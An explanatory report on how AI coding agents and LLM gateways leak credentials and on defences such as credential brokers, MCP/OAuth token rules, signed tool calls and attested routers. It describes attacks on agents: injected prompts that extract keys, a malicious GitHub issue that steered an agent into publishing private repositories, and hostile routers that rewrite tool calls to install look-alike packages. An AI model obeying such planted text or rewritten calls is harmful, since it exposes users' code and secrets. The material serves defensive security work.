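The company advised users to fix the logging bug by upgrading to version 1.82.3 or later, and to review old logs and replace any exposed keys. Six days later, the newest releases on PyPI were the malicious 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. A user who followed the advice that morning without specifying a version could have installed one of them.

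The second was the GitHub token that Claude Code sometimes puts into the body of a reply. If the model wrote the token, the token must already have been in its context, so it had reached the provider as well as the gateway's logs.

Stripping the headers would not remove a token from the body. Monitoring software can also save keys, even when the gateway's own logs contain none. Braintrust, which sells tools for recording what AI applications do, disclosed that its add-on for LiteLLM had been saving provider credentials with its records. Its fix records only request settings from a list of fields known to be safe. This is safer than deleting fields known to be dangerous, because LiteLLM accepts settings under arbitrary names. Braintrust warns that, for the same reason, a search of old records can miss a key.

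Lists of safe fields do not work for the body of a message, which is free text. A company can scan message bodies for secrets, with the gaps that Apiiro found, or not store the bodies. Not storing them is safer but leaves less evidence after an attack. A compromise is to store them for a few days where few people can read them.

A gateway's database is a more obvious target than its logs. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but Obsidian Security notes that the salt key that decrypts them is on the gateway's host, along with the master key and the database password. Keys in the gateway's configuration or environment are in plain text. The encryption therefore protects the stored keys if someone steals only a copy of the database, but not if an intruder controls the host. If the gateway also connects agents to their tools, the intruder gets access tokens for those services too.

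### Comparing two tokens

The following comparison uses invented numbers. Token A belongs to the owner of an organisation on a code host. Token B lets an agent work on a single repository.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions permitted | Read, change or delete code in 40 repositories, publish releases, add members | Read one repository and propose changes to it |
| Time available | 120 days | 15 minutes |
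| Parties that saw it | 6: the agent's machine, the code host, the model provider, two routers and a logging service | 2: the agent's machine and the code host |

If each party independently leaks a token with probability 1%, the chance of a leak is 5.9% for A and 2.0% for B, and the other differences between A and B are larger.

The value of a short lifetime depends on how fast the thief is. Suppose that a theft happens at a random moment in a token's lifetime L and that the thief needs a time D to make use of it. The chance that the token still works is

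1 − D/L if D < L, and 0 otherwise.

For the attacker in the October LiteLLM compromise, D was about four and a half hours. With that delay, token B would always have expired, while token A would still work 99.8% of the time. If an automated thief needs only five minutes, B still works 67% of the time. This case is realistic, since some resellers have used exposed keys within minutes. When B still works, only its narrow scope limits the harm. The thief can copy one repository's code and propose a bad change, which a reviewer can reject.

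Token A may also let a thief keep access after it stops working, because an owner can add a member or create new tokens. Multiplying the three rows into one harm score would hide this, and the score would depend mostly on the arbitrary choice of 120 days.

The table omits a drawback of short-lived tokens. The agent needs a new one every 15 minutes, and to get it the agent must use another credential, which usually lasts longer. If that credential is stored in a file beside the agent, a thief can take it instead of the token, which is one reason some designs keep it in a separate component.

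### Why replacing a leaked key can fail

Rotating a leaked key means issuing a new key, moving every program over to it and cancelling the old one. Only cancelling the old key stops a thief, but that step is also the most likely to break something, so people postpone or forget it. LiteLLM's team noticed its exposed master key in May but left it working, which led to the October compromise.

Companies can also wrongly believe they have replaced stolen secrets. Xakep's *Компрометация LiteLLM привела к утечке терабайтов учетных данных* (2026) reports that one of the largest American technology companies told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont in August that it had long since changed the secrets stolen in March. Beaumont checked, and nearly all the stolen secrets still worked. The company may have issued new keys without cancelling the old ones.

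On LangWatch's gateway, a rotated key remains valid for another 24 hours so that programs have time to switch. The documentation therefore tells administrators to revoke a publicly exposed key instead of rotating it, because revocation stops the key permanently. Revoking a gateway key does not affect a provider key that leaked with it, which the documentation says administrators must fix with the provider.

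When several credentials leak together, replacing them one at a time is risky, as Aqua Security's response at Trivy showed. An intruder may be able to use an old credential that still works to read the replacements for the others. It is safer to cancel all the leaked credentials at once and accept an outage.

The tool-integration company Composio (2026) faced the wider version of this problem after an intrusion in May. It warned customers that their products would stop working unless they replaced their API keys by a deadline, and recommended that they ask their own users to revoke the tokens for connected accounts. Replacing a Composio key left those tokens valid because they belonged to other people and worked at other services.

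A key may also encrypt other credentials, which makes replacing it risky. LiteLLM's *Rotating the Master Key* explains that the gateway encrypts stored credentials with the master key if the operator has not set a salt key. Changing the master key carelessly can then make all the provider keys in the database unreadable, which gives operators a strong incentive to delay the change, especially on a busy gateway.

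Sometimes a key's owner never learns that it leaked. In the archive from the March attack, Hudson Rock could link 118,829 of the dumps from build machines to company domains, but many files contained passwords and keys that looked valid and had nothing to identify their owners. In one dump, an engineer's email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, while a server name pointed to its subsidiary AdsWizz. Companies that ran the bad versions therefore have to replace every key those machines could reach, even if no one contacts them.

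A replacement key is no safer than the old one if the malware is still on the machine or the log still records keys. Whoever replaces the key has to close the leak first, and afterwards check the accounts for tokens and members that the thief added.

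## Designs that keep keys away from the agent

Keys leak from environment variables, settings files and logs mostly because the agent, or a program it starts, can read them. But an agent can propose a change to a code host or send a request to a model provider without seeing the key, if it goes through a credential broker. A credential broker is a component that holds the keys and makes authenticated calls for the agent. The agent asks for an action, and the broker decides whether to carry it out and, if so, adds the key.

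Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) explain in *CapSeal* that encryption protects a stored key only until a program needs it, because an ordinary program then holds the key in readable form. Companies already run key-management systems that use a key for an application without handing it over, but these systems are designed on the assumption that the application will make only appropriate requests. That assumption is less safe for an agent, because the text it reads can change what it requests. A broker for agents therefore has to limit what they can do with a key as well as hide it.

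### One call through a credential broker

Suppose the coding agent has repaired the build and is about to open a pull request, a proposed change that other people review before it takes effect. The broker, a separate program on the developer's machine, holds the token for the code host. The sequence below mostly follows CapSeal.

1. The agent sends a request that names the action, the repository and the contents of the change. It refers to the token only by a label, so planted text that tells the agent to reveal the token can obtain nothing but the label.
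2. The broker checks who is asking. The two programs communicate over a local connection on which the operating system reports the calling process, so another program cannot simply claim to be the agent.
3. The broker compares the request with its policy. For a web request, the policy specifies the method, host, path and permitted form of the body, which stops a call to another repository or to an attacker's server. If the request passes, the broker issues a handle, a temporary reference that works only in that session. Every use of the handle needs a new sequence number, a one-time value and a recent timestamp, so a copy from a log is useless elsewhere.
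4. The broker adds the token. It first rejects any authorization header that the agent supplied. Otherwise an attacker could have the agent upload the source code to the attacker's own account at the permitted code host, using the attacker's key.
5. The broker sends the call over its own encrypted connection. For commands on remote machines, CapSeal also compares the machine's cryptographic identity with one recorded in advance, so a call that someone has redirected to an impostor fails.
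6. The broker cleans the reply. Some services repeat parts of a request in an answer or error message, and the broker strips the token before the agent sees the text. It can remove only secrets it knows. If the policy allowed a call that creates a new access token, the reply would contain a secret the broker had never seen, so the policy should forbid such calls.
7. The broker records the request, its decision and the outcome. Each entry contains cryptographic evidence of the entry before it, so later edits show. The record stops nothing by itself, but it lets the owner find out what a hijacked agent did.

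### Brokers that people have built

The simplest design, which Maiti describes for the healthcare company's OpenClaw agents, uses a sidecar, a helper container that runs beside the agent's own. The sidecar holds the Anthropic key, the GitHub and Linear tokens and the Google Cloud keys. The agent sends a model request to an address on its own machine, and the sidecar adds the key, forwards the request to Anthropic and returns the reply. The sidecar also limits how often the agent can call, how much it can send and which hosts it can reach. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the sidecar while the takeover lasts but cannot copy the keys.

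Maiti writes that the sidecar design eliminates the kind of exposure that the company's audit found, but reports no separate test of it. The company was still migrating to the setup that includes the sidecar, and the newest machine image, from March 9, 2026, still kept credentials in files. The new setup's network rules also let the security-audit agent reach Google Cloud's metadata endpoint. This internal address often supplies cloud credentials to programs on a cloud machine, so the agent may be able to get credentials there without needing the sidecar's keys.

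Jin and colleagues tested a prototype of CapSeal against two setups in which the agent holds the key. When a scripted prompt tried to make the agent reveal an API key for a web service, both comparison setups leaked it in every run and CapSeal never did. CapSeal's result follows almost directly from its design, since its agent doesn't have the key. None of the systems leaked credentials for SSH, the standard protocol for running commands on remote machines.

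In their other security test, the researchers tried calls to forbidden hosts and forbidden commands. None succeeded on any system, including the two setups without a broker, so the test provides no evidence that CapSeal's narrow permissions prevent misuse. The confidence intervals imply about 100 runs of each case, so the attacks were too weak to succeed against any system, rather than too few.

The broker added 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. The test servers were local and the SSH connection was already open, but even a delay many times longer would be negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

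Several parts of CapSeal are only plans. Jin and colleagues did not evaluate keys stored in secure hardware or SSH commands on real remote hosts. In one passage, they describe a version of the broker that runs inside a protected area of the processor as an existing extension, but when they discuss the prototype's limits, they exclude it from the first version.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker already in production. All five researchers work for Corvic, which makes the broker, so they had a stake in a good result. On Corvic's platform, code that an agent writes runs in a sandbox. The code names a connector, a stored record of one outside service's address and key. A component outside the sandbox adds the key, but only to requests to that address.

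On September 27, 2026, the researchers ran 16 probes from inside the sandbox, and all 16 gave the results they had written down beforehand. A call to GitHub succeeded although the code contained no key. The researchers found no key in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 places where programs usually store credentials. Services that send back whatever they receive returned no key. A request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of credentials even while the GitHub connector was attached. The addresses that supply credentials on cloud machines did not respond.

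The successful GitHub call matters most, because a sandbox that never added a key to anything would also pass all the leak tests. The call through the other connector, for the economic data service FRED, failed because Corvic's record put the key in a header, whereas FRED expects it in the web address. The leak tests with that connector therefore provide little evidence about whether the vault protects a key while using it. The researchers deserve credit for publishing the failure, which also shows that a broker can hold a key safely and still be set up wrongly.

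The sixteen probes, all run on one day, were a functional check. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, the renewal of expired tokens or a permitted service that becomes malicious. They also did not verify how Corvic encrypts stored keys, separates its customers or controls its administrators' access.

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform where the tool server holds the key instead. The platform runs each tool server in its own container and gives a key only to the container that needs it, so the agent's process and the model never have it. This protects the key from a misled model but not from a malicious tool server. A tool like postmark-mcp would still receive the credentials for its own service. The platform also gives each agent its own cryptographic identity when it starts and deletes that identity when the agent stops, by default after five idle minutes.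 Benkovich and Valkov work for the company behind Agyn and report no security tests. In their comparison of five platforms, only Agyn has all seven features they looked for.

### Short-lived, exchanged and bound tokens

A broker can store an ordinary API key, but whoever steals the key from the broker can use it anywhere. Several standards make a stolen credential less useful. Most extend OAuth, the protocol behind web pages where a user signs in and grants an application limited access. An authorization server, which may belong to the identity provider, issues tokens, and the service that receives a token checks it.

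The simplest way to limit a token is to give it a short lifetime. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the July 28 version of the specification, authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens. A broker can keep the longer-lived refresh token, which is used to get new access tokens, and give the agent only short-lived tokens or none at all.

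*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another with different limits. Suppose a tool server receives the developer's token and needs to fetch a build log from another service. The tool server sends that token, called the subject token, to the authorization server and names the target service and the scope it wants. It can add an actor token that identifies the tool server itself. The authorization server applies its policy and returns a new token, which in the standard's example works at one service for one minute.

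The new token can express impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the token identifies only the developer, so the build service can't detect that a program made the call. With delegation, the token names both the developer and the program, so the service's log can show that the program acted for the developer. Delegation is better for investigating an incident, but according to the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), existing specifications define no consistent way to represent an agent that acts for a user.

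Exchange has its own risks. It does not cancel the original token, which a thief can continue to use. If the authorization server doesn't check which program is asking, a thief can also trade a stolen token for further ones. And a request for several services and several scopes grants every combination:

rights = scopes × services.

A token with three scopes at four services carries up to 12 rights, even if the task needs two of them.

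Gateways can also exchange the wrong token. According to LiteLLM's *v1.101.0rc1*, its gateway used to accept a gateway key as the subject token for some tool servers and silently exchange it. A gateway key authorizes a program to use the gateway but doesn't identify the person requesting access to a tool. The gateway now rejects such requests, and callers must send the gateway key and the identity provider's token separately.

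Binding, as in DPoP, makes the caller sign a statement for each request. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify that the statement contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. The service can also require the statement to include a value the service has just chosen, which prevents a thief from preparing statements in advance.

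The DPoP statement does not cover the request body. DPoP relies on TLS to protect the body, so an intermediary that decrypts the traffic could change it and forward it with the genuine statement. Malicious code inside the agent could use a signing key stored there, so the key belongs in a broker that signs only permitted requests for the agent.

### The current MCP authorization rules

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how MCP applies these ideas to remote tool servers. The agent first calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses and tells the agent where to find a document that names its trusted authorization servers. The agent opens a browser window, where the user signs in and approves access. The authorization server returns a one-time code. The agent trades this code for an access token, which it includes with every request to the tool server.

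The rules are strictest about a token's audience, meaning the server it is for. The agent must name the tool server both when the user approves access and when it exchanges the authorization code for the token. The tool server must reject any token that the authorization server did not issue for it. Without this check, a malicious tool server could use the token an agent sends it at another server that trusts the same identity provider.

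A tool server also must not pass the client's token through to another service. If it needs data from the code host, it must obtain a separate token for that host, for example through token exchange. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding tokens lets callers get around the server's usage limits. The code host's log may also record the wrong party, which makes an incident hard to investigate, and a thief with a stolen token could use the server to extract data.

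The July version tightened the rules without changing their basis. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, discusses six refinements and notes that all apply long-established OAuth practice. The most important for security requires the agent to check which authorization server sent an approval, whenever the reply includes that information. This counters the mix-up attack, in which someone who controls one authorization server gets the agent to send it a code or token issued by an honest one.

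The rules still leave gaps. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the rules cover only servers that the agent reaches over the web. A tool server that runs as a local program should take its credentials from its environment, where any process it starts can normally read them. The core rules also use bearer tokens. Fett and colleagues argued in 2023 that limiting a token's audience was too cumbersome for many deployments and that binding the token to its sender was more robust. MCP instead made the audience limit compulsory, which stops a token from working at the wrong server but still lets a thief use it at the server it was issued for.

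Practice probably lags behind the rules. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites Astrix Security's 2025 analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers. The analysis, which predates the July version, found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth.

### Keys in hardware and permission slips with signatures

Ganesan's own proposal, from November 2026, adapts passkeys to agents. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys for one website. The private key stays on the user's device, and the browser gives the device the identity of the site requesting the sign-in, so a user on a fake site cannot be tricked into signing in to the real one. Agents can't use passkeys directly because each use needs a gesture from a person.

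In the proposal, a separate program called the authenticator creates a key for each pair of agent and service inside secure hardware, such as a laptop's security chip. The hardware signs with the key but never releases it. The agent's runtime, the program that launches the agent and owns its network connections, reads the service's address from the live connection, so the model can request an action but can't choose the address the authenticator signs for.

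A person limits what the key may do by signing a mandate with their passkey. The mandate names the agent's key, the permitted services and actions, an expiry date, and the actions that need fresh approval. For these actions, the authenticator sends a description of the exact action to the person's phone. The signature on the approval covers only that action, so nobody can reuse it. After checking the signatures, the service issues a short-lived token that DPoP binds to the agent's key. An agent that delegates part of its task to another agent can pass on only a subset of its own permissions.

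The service itself verifies the mandate, which is stronger than relying on a broker's policy but requires the service to support the scheme. CapSeal and the sidecar, by contrast, work with unmodified services. If a service does not support the scheme, Ganesan's design lets the authenticator obtain an ordinary token through a broker, hide it from the model and mark the action as less well protected.

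Ganesan applies the design to five recent attacks and concludes that it would have blocked three and contained two, but has not built a full implementation and reports no measurements. In one of the three, malicious versions of the build tool Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025. Ganesan's conclusion is reasonable as far as theft goes, because keys kept in hardware are not on the disk to be copied.

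The design is less certain to prevent misuse on the agent's own machine. The authenticator refuses to sign for programs outside the agent's family of processes, which Ganesan says would keep out, for example, a compromised package's installation script. But if the agent itself installs the package, the script appears to belong to that family. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process asked for a signature, and relies on human approval for the riskiest actions.

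### Permitted actions for a bad purpose

A broker checks whether an action is allowed but not why the agent requested it, so an attacker can still exploit the agent's permissions, a failure known as the confused-deputy problem. Ganesan describes a 2025 case in which a malicious issue (a public bug report) led an agent to read private repositories through GitHub's tool server and publish their contents in a public pull request. The agent's token covered every repository the user could reach. A broker with the same token and an equally broad policy would have made the same calls, even though the agent would never have seen the key.

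Kenney and colleagues concede this point in their own scores. They rated eight threats before and after adding the vault by multiplying likelihood and impact, each scored from one to five. The score for sending a key to the wrong service fell from 20 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, and the score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. These scores are judgments by Corvic employees, not measurements. Kenney and colleagues recommend running an established injection benchmark against the vault, which would replace the injection estimate with a measured result.

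The best reply is to narrow the permissions. A policy that allowed access only to the public repository would have stopped the agent in the GitHub case from reading the private ones. A broker can also limit combinations of actions, for example by refusing any public post in a session that has read private data. This would block some legitimate work, and the broker would need a way to identify private data. A permitted change can still harm a single repository, so somebody has to review the agent's proposals.

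Tool servers can become confused deputies too. Some connect many agents to an outside service under a single application identity. Once the user approves the connection, the outside service remembers the approval in the user's browser. An attacker can then register a new agent program and get the user to open a link. The outside service skips its approval page, and the attacker receives access in the user's name. MCP therefore requires such a server to ask the user to approve each new program separately, showing its name, the permissions it requests and where the access will be sent.

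That protects the moment of approval, but an agent may make hundreds of calls afterwards. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) notes that OAuth can establish that a grant is valid, but "It does not tell you the agent should have wanted it."

### The broker as a new intermediary

A broker stores keys in one place, so anyone who breaks into it gets all of them, as with a central gateway. The risk depends on where the broker runs and how many agents share it.

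A local broker that serves one agent adds little risk, because the keys were already on that machine, usually in files that any of the developer's programs could read. Malware with full control of the machine could steal the keys from the broker, but it could also have stolen them from the files. Jin and colleagues exclude such malware from their threat model, as do most designs without special hardware. The broker still comes from a supplier, and a malicious update to it would be worse than one to almost anything else on the machine. A small program that changes rarely is easier to review than a large gateway.

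A hosted vault is an intermediary that sends the calls and receives the replies, so its operator can read them, change them and act in the user's name. The May 2026 intrusion at Composio, a tool-integration company, shows how much work a break-in can create for customers. A hosted vault makes sense for a business that would otherwise leave keys in dozens of places, provided that the tokens in it have narrow permissions and expire quickly. A buyer should first ask about the properties that Kenney and colleagues left unverified in Corvic's vault, such as the separation between customers.

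### The cost of narrow permissions

Someone has to write the policies, which in CapSeal can specify the host, path, method and body format for each kind of call. A team with ten agents that each use six services in three ways would need up to 180 entries, though many would repeat. Services also change, so a policy that was once correct may later block legitimate calls. Developers under time pressure will be tempted to allow everything, in which case the broker still hides the keys but no longer limits what agents can do with them.

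MCP lets an agent start with few permissions and gain more as the task needs them. When the agent tries something its token doesn't cover, the tool server returns the name of the missing permission, and the agent asks the user for it. The agent requests its old permissions along with the new one so that it doesn't lose access. Over a long session, the token can therefore only become broader, unless someone starts a new session. CapSeal's handles avoid this because each one covers a specific action and expires.

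Permission prompts also depend on users paying attention to them. A user who has turned off one kind of prompt will probably click through another. Ganesan expects approval fatigue and tries to limit it by asking only about the actions listed in the mandate, but has no user studies showing that people read such prompts carefully.

A better approach is to block more actions outright and ask the user about fewer. A rule that a build-repair agent can never delete a repository doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so it still works when people are busy. Approval requests should be rare and limited to actions the user might want, such as publishing a release. Kenney and colleagues suggest requiring approval for transfers of money, deletion, publication, changes to permissions, bulk exports and expensive calls. For a coding agent, that would mean a few requests a week rather than dozens a day.

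### The build job with a hostile router

Suppose the developer's router is hostile and can read the traffic and rewrite tool calls. The broker runs under a separate account, so the agent cannot open the broker's files. The broker's policy allows the agent to read one repository and propose changes to it.

| What the router's operator tries | With keys on the agent's machine | With keys in a broker |
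|---|---|---|
| Find the repository token in the traffic | Works if a file or tool output has shown it to the model | Fails, because the agent never had the token |
| Have the agent run a command that collects keys | Works | Finds none of the keys the broker holds |
| Use a copied token a week later | Works until it expires or the owner cancels it | Fails, because there is no copy |
| Delete another repository | Works if the token allows it | The broker refuses |
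| Propose a change with a hidden weakness | Works | Works, and the broker records it |
| Install a package with a name close to lodash | Works | Works |
| Read the source code, or a database password in the build log | Works | Works |

The broker cuts off the operator's access when the session ends, whereas someone who stole the developer's own token could return months later from another machine, as the attacker did at LiteLLM in October.

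While the session lasts, the broker can't distinguish the router's requests from the model's, because a rewritten tool call comes from the same process in the same format. The router's operator can therefore have the agent fetch every file in the permitted repository, and receives those files when the agent sends them to the model in its next request.

Approval works better with a broker than with an agent's built-in review, whose questions and verdicts pass through the router. An authenticator of the kind Ganesan describes sends the approval request directly to the developer's phone, so the router cannot alter it and the developer sees the action that will happen. If the agent's text mentions a missing package but the phone shows a request to publish a release, an attentive developer will notice.

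A broker protects a key from the agent but not from the party that receives the call, which for the model key is the router. If the router issued the key, its operator already knows it. Some routers instead let customers supply their own key for the model provider, and the broker then attaches that key and sends it to the router, because the router is the permitted destination. Customers of such a router should use a provider key with a low spending limit and no access to stored files.

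The most dangerous remaining attack is the package with a name close to lodash, because its installation script runs on the developer's machine. The script finds no keys, but because the agent started it, it may be able to send requests to the broker. The developer can prevent that by running installations in a separate container that can reach only the package registry.

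## Proving where a tool call came from

A broker keeps the developer's keys away from a hostile router, but the router can still replace lodash with a similarly named package in a tool call, because the agent cannot tell whether the model wrote the call. Researchers have worked out two ways to protect the integrity of responses without removing the router. In one, the model provider signs the tool call, and a program beside the agent checks the signature before anything runs. In the other, the router handles messages inside protected hardware, and the developer's machine checks which code is running there before sending a request.

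### Signing the call instead of the message

A provider can hold a private key for signing and publish a matching public key, with which anyone can check its signatures. The obvious plan is to sign the exact bytes of each reply. That fails with honest routers, because a router often parses a reply and writes it out again. These two lines give the agent the same instruction:

`{"name": "run", "arguments": {"command": "npm install lodash"}}`

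`{"arguments":{"command":"npm install lodash"},"name":"run"}`

The bytes differ, so a signature on the first line is invalid for the second. If an honest router set off an alarm on every reply, users would soon switch the check off.

Luo and colleagues avoid this problem in sign-c, the defence they published in May 2026 together with their attacks. It places a signing gateway in front of the model and a small local proxy, called a shim, beside the agent. The agent sends its requests to the shim as if it were the provider, so neither the agent nor the model has to change. Before signing, the gateway reduces the reply to a canonical form κ(c), which keeps only the fields that determine what the agent does next. These are the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the finish reason, which indicates whether the model is done or waiting for a tool. Changing even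 one letter of the package name changes κ(c), but reordering the fields does not.

The gateway then signs

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩,

where s is the session, t the turn, q the request, c the tool call and H a hash function. The shim knows s, t and q, because it sent the request. It recomputes b from them and from the call c′ that arrived, and passes c′ to the agent only if the result matches b and the signature is valid.

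The hash of the call exposes a rewritten command. The session and turn stop a router from replaying a genuine signed call. The hash of the request matters because a router's operator can open an account with the provider, ask the model to write any command, and get a valid signature on it. The shim rejects that command because it answers a different request.

Luo and colleagues also suggest a simpler standard, in which the provider signs only H(κ(c)) and sends the signature in a reply header. This version would lose the protection against replayed and borrowed calls, so the signature should also cover the session and request.

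The shim signs its requests in the same way, and the gateway checks them. For requests, the canonical form has to cover more than tool calls, since a router can mislead the model by adding a sentence to the system prompt. Luo and colleagues define κ by the tool calls and the finish reason, so a provider would have to specify which other parts of a request κ keeps. Their optional encryption of the message body would also reveal such an addition, or any other change made between shim and gateway.

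### Keys the router cannot touch

If the shim accepted unsigned replies for compatibility, a hostile router would delete the signature. The shim therefore needs an advance record of which providers sign and with which keys, and it treats an unsigned reply from any of them like one with an invalid signature.

The key and this policy must not arrive through the router, which could replace them. If the shim can reach the provider's website, it fetches them from there over an ordinary encrypted connection. Otherwise, the shim's publisher builds them into the program, much as browsers ship with a list of sites that must always use encryption. The user then depends on the installed shim being genuine, so a customer whose reseller also supplies the agent software would have to get the shim from somebody else.

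The table follows the build job through verification. The model has answered with `npm install lodash`, and the gateway has signed the call.

| What the router does | What the shim finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reorders the fields | The same canonical form and a valid signature | The agent installs lodash |
| Changes lodash to a similar name | A call that does not match the signed hash | The shim discards it |
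| Removes the signature | No signature where its policy requires one | The shim discards it |
| Delivers a signed call from an earlier turn | The wrong turn | The shim discards it |
| Delivers a command that the model wrote for the operator's own account | The wrong session and request | The shim discards it |
| Sends the request to a provider the shim does not know | A signature from the wrong key | The shim discards it |
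| Changes only the text for the developer | Nothing, because the text is unsigned | The agent installs lodash, and the developer reads the altered text |
| Withholds the reply | No reply | The job stops |

Only the altered text gets through, and an attacker could use it to ask the developer to run a command by hand. If an agent executes code found in the free text of a reply, the canonical form would also need to cover that code.

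If the shim rejects calls signed with unknown keys, a marketplace that picks among many hosts for an open-weight model can only use hosts whose keys the shim has. A provider that offers several models would also need to sign with a separate key for each, or include the model's name in what it signs, to expose a router that requests a cheaper model than the user chose.

### Test results for sign-c

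Luo and colleagues ran sign-c on New API, the router they had used for their attacks, with their own gateway signing in place of a provider. The shim rejected all 353 tampered solutions from APPS and all 58 from Django. On AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6, no rewriting attack succeeded. The agent completed 80.9% of its users' tasks under attack, against 87.2% without, so blocking a forged call does not always let the agent finish the task. The finding that no forgeries were accepted doesn't depend much on the number of tests, because a router without the private key would have to break the signature scheme to forge a call.

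The false-alarm result depends on the tests. The shim wrongly rejected none of 694 untampered AgentDojo replies, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.43% on the false-alarm rate if the replies are independent. For an agent that makes 200 tool calls a day, that limit allows almost one false alarm daily. The tests also covered only reordered fields and changed whitespace, but many routers regroup a streamed reply or convert between providers' formats. A converting router that issued its own identifiers for tool calls would break the signature, since the identifier is part of the canonical form.

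The complete process added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to a call, of which signing took 1.96. The total added latency was 0.0167% of the model's median response time of 17.8 seconds.

No provider took part in this research deployment, but a provider would have to offer the service in practice. If another company ran the gateway, it would be one more intermediary able to read every message, and its signature would show only what the gateway had received from the model.

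### Streams, and routers that are supposed to change things

Providers usually send a reply in pieces as the model writes it, and a signature at the end comes too late for an agent that acts on an early piece. A shim can hold back each tool call until it has checked the signature, which delays only the call. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a way to check the whole stream, text included. The provider computes a running hash over the pieces C₁, C₂, and so on:

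chain_i = H(chain_{i−1} ‖ H(i ‖ C_i)),

where ‖ joins two values and chain₀ comes from the request. A router that deletes, inserts or reorders a piece changes every later value. The provider signs the last value and can also sign earlier ones, so the client can distinguish a verified beginning from a complete reply.

AEX covers the text, which closes the gap that sign-c leaves there. But a router breaks the chain even if it only regroups the pieces. Guan therefore lets a router that the client trusts sign a receipt for each change it makes. A receipt proves who made the change, but not that it was harmless. Guan has tested AEX only as a prototype with simulated services.

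Routers that choose the model or add their own instructions need more than a signature, because the request the provider signs for differs from the one the client sent. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriRouter*, combine a certificate from the provider with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The client accepts a reply Y from model M only if some request R exists for which three things hold:

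- M is one of the models that the router's rules allow for the client's request.
- R contains the client's messages unchanged, plus only additions from a list the router committed to in advance.
- Y is M's reply to R.

The rules and the list stay secret, so an independent auditor has to review them beforehand. A gateway that shortens prompts would fail the test for R, because the scheme allows additions but not deletions.

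The certificate takes the provider 3.84 milliseconds. On a server with 32 virtual processors, proving the choice of model took 21.92 seconds on average and proving the additions took 4.24 seconds. Most of the proving overlaps with the model's own work, so it added 4.08 seconds to a turn that otherwise took 28.68 seconds, or 0.11 seconds if the router kept one model for the whole session. A coding agent makes many short turns, which leave less time for this overlap, so its router would need to keep one model per session.

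### AEGIS, a router that proves what code it runs

Signing needs the provider's help, while AEGIS, the router that Xie and colleagues built, needs the router operator's cooperation, and the provider notices nothing unusual. AEGIS relies on remote attestation, which *TrustMee* (2026) defines as a prover sending evidence of its state to a distant verifier.

AEGIS handles messages in an enclave, an area of a computer that the processor isolates so that even the machine's administrator cannot read or change what runs there. Xie and colleagues used AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclave service for cloud customers. When a program starts in an enclave, the platform computes a hash of the exact program image, called a measurement. On request, the platform issues a signed document containing the measurement, and the signature can be traced to the platform's maker.

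A measurement identifies code but does not show that the code is harmless. AEGIS uses a reproducible build so that users can check the code themselves. Anyone who compiles the published source code by the published recipe gets an identical image with the same measurement. The user or their coding agent reads the source, builds it, and records the resulting measurement as the only one to accept, because an image built from different source code would have a different measurement. The operator must also enter each release in an append-only public log, so it cannot secretly show one customer a special version.

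Before each session, a small proxy on the developer's machine sends the enclave a random number and receives the signed document. The proxy checks the platform's signature, the measurement, the random number and a hash of the connection's certificate. The hash ties the document to this connection, and the random number rules out an old document. The proxy sends the build log, the project files and the router key only if every check passes. Other enclave gateways let the client check after the reply has arrived, when the operator of a fake gateway would already have the messages.

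The program inside the enclave forwards the request to the provider byte for byte and returns the reply unchanged. The list of permitted destinations is part of the measured image. The operator's own software runs outside the enclave and still checks the customer's account, chooses a provider account and does the billing. It can only pick a destination from the list by name, not supply an address, so it cannot divert the request to fix the build to a server of its own or replace lodash with another package in the reply.

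All four attacks that Liu and colleagues described failed on AEGIS. Xie and colleagues also checked the order of the steps with ProVerif, a program that searches an abstract model of a protocol for attacks, and confirmed that the protocol needs every one of its checks. That analysis assumes that the code in the enclave forwards messages unchanged, and the evidence for this comes from testing and reading the code.

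The trusted code is short enough to read, at 851 lines in five files. A broader count gives 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the closest open-source alternative, which also chooses providers and handles payment inside its enclave. To see whether a user's own agent could do the audit, Xie and colleagues planted ten violations in the code. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither flagged the clean version. With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for Codex's detection rate is 44% to 97%. A dishonest author would hide a violation with more care than researchers planting one as a test. Users also have to trust the compiler and the base software, which many projects share.

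The router added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 for the same code without an enclave. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte message and 183 for a four-megabyte message. A coding agent that resends a long history may have delays closer to these larger figures, but they are still small compared with the model's response time.

### What the operator of an AEGIS router still learns

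The operator sees the length and timing of every message, the account, the provider and the number of tokens. Earlier researchers, whom Xie and colleagues cite, reconstructed text from the sizes and timing of encrypted pieces in a streamed reply, since those sizes follow the lengths of the words. A router's operator is better placed to do this than an outsider, because it handles every connection and can use its own provider accounts to collect training examples. The enclave could pad every piece to a standard size, which the operator couldn't switch off, but the prototype doesn't do this.

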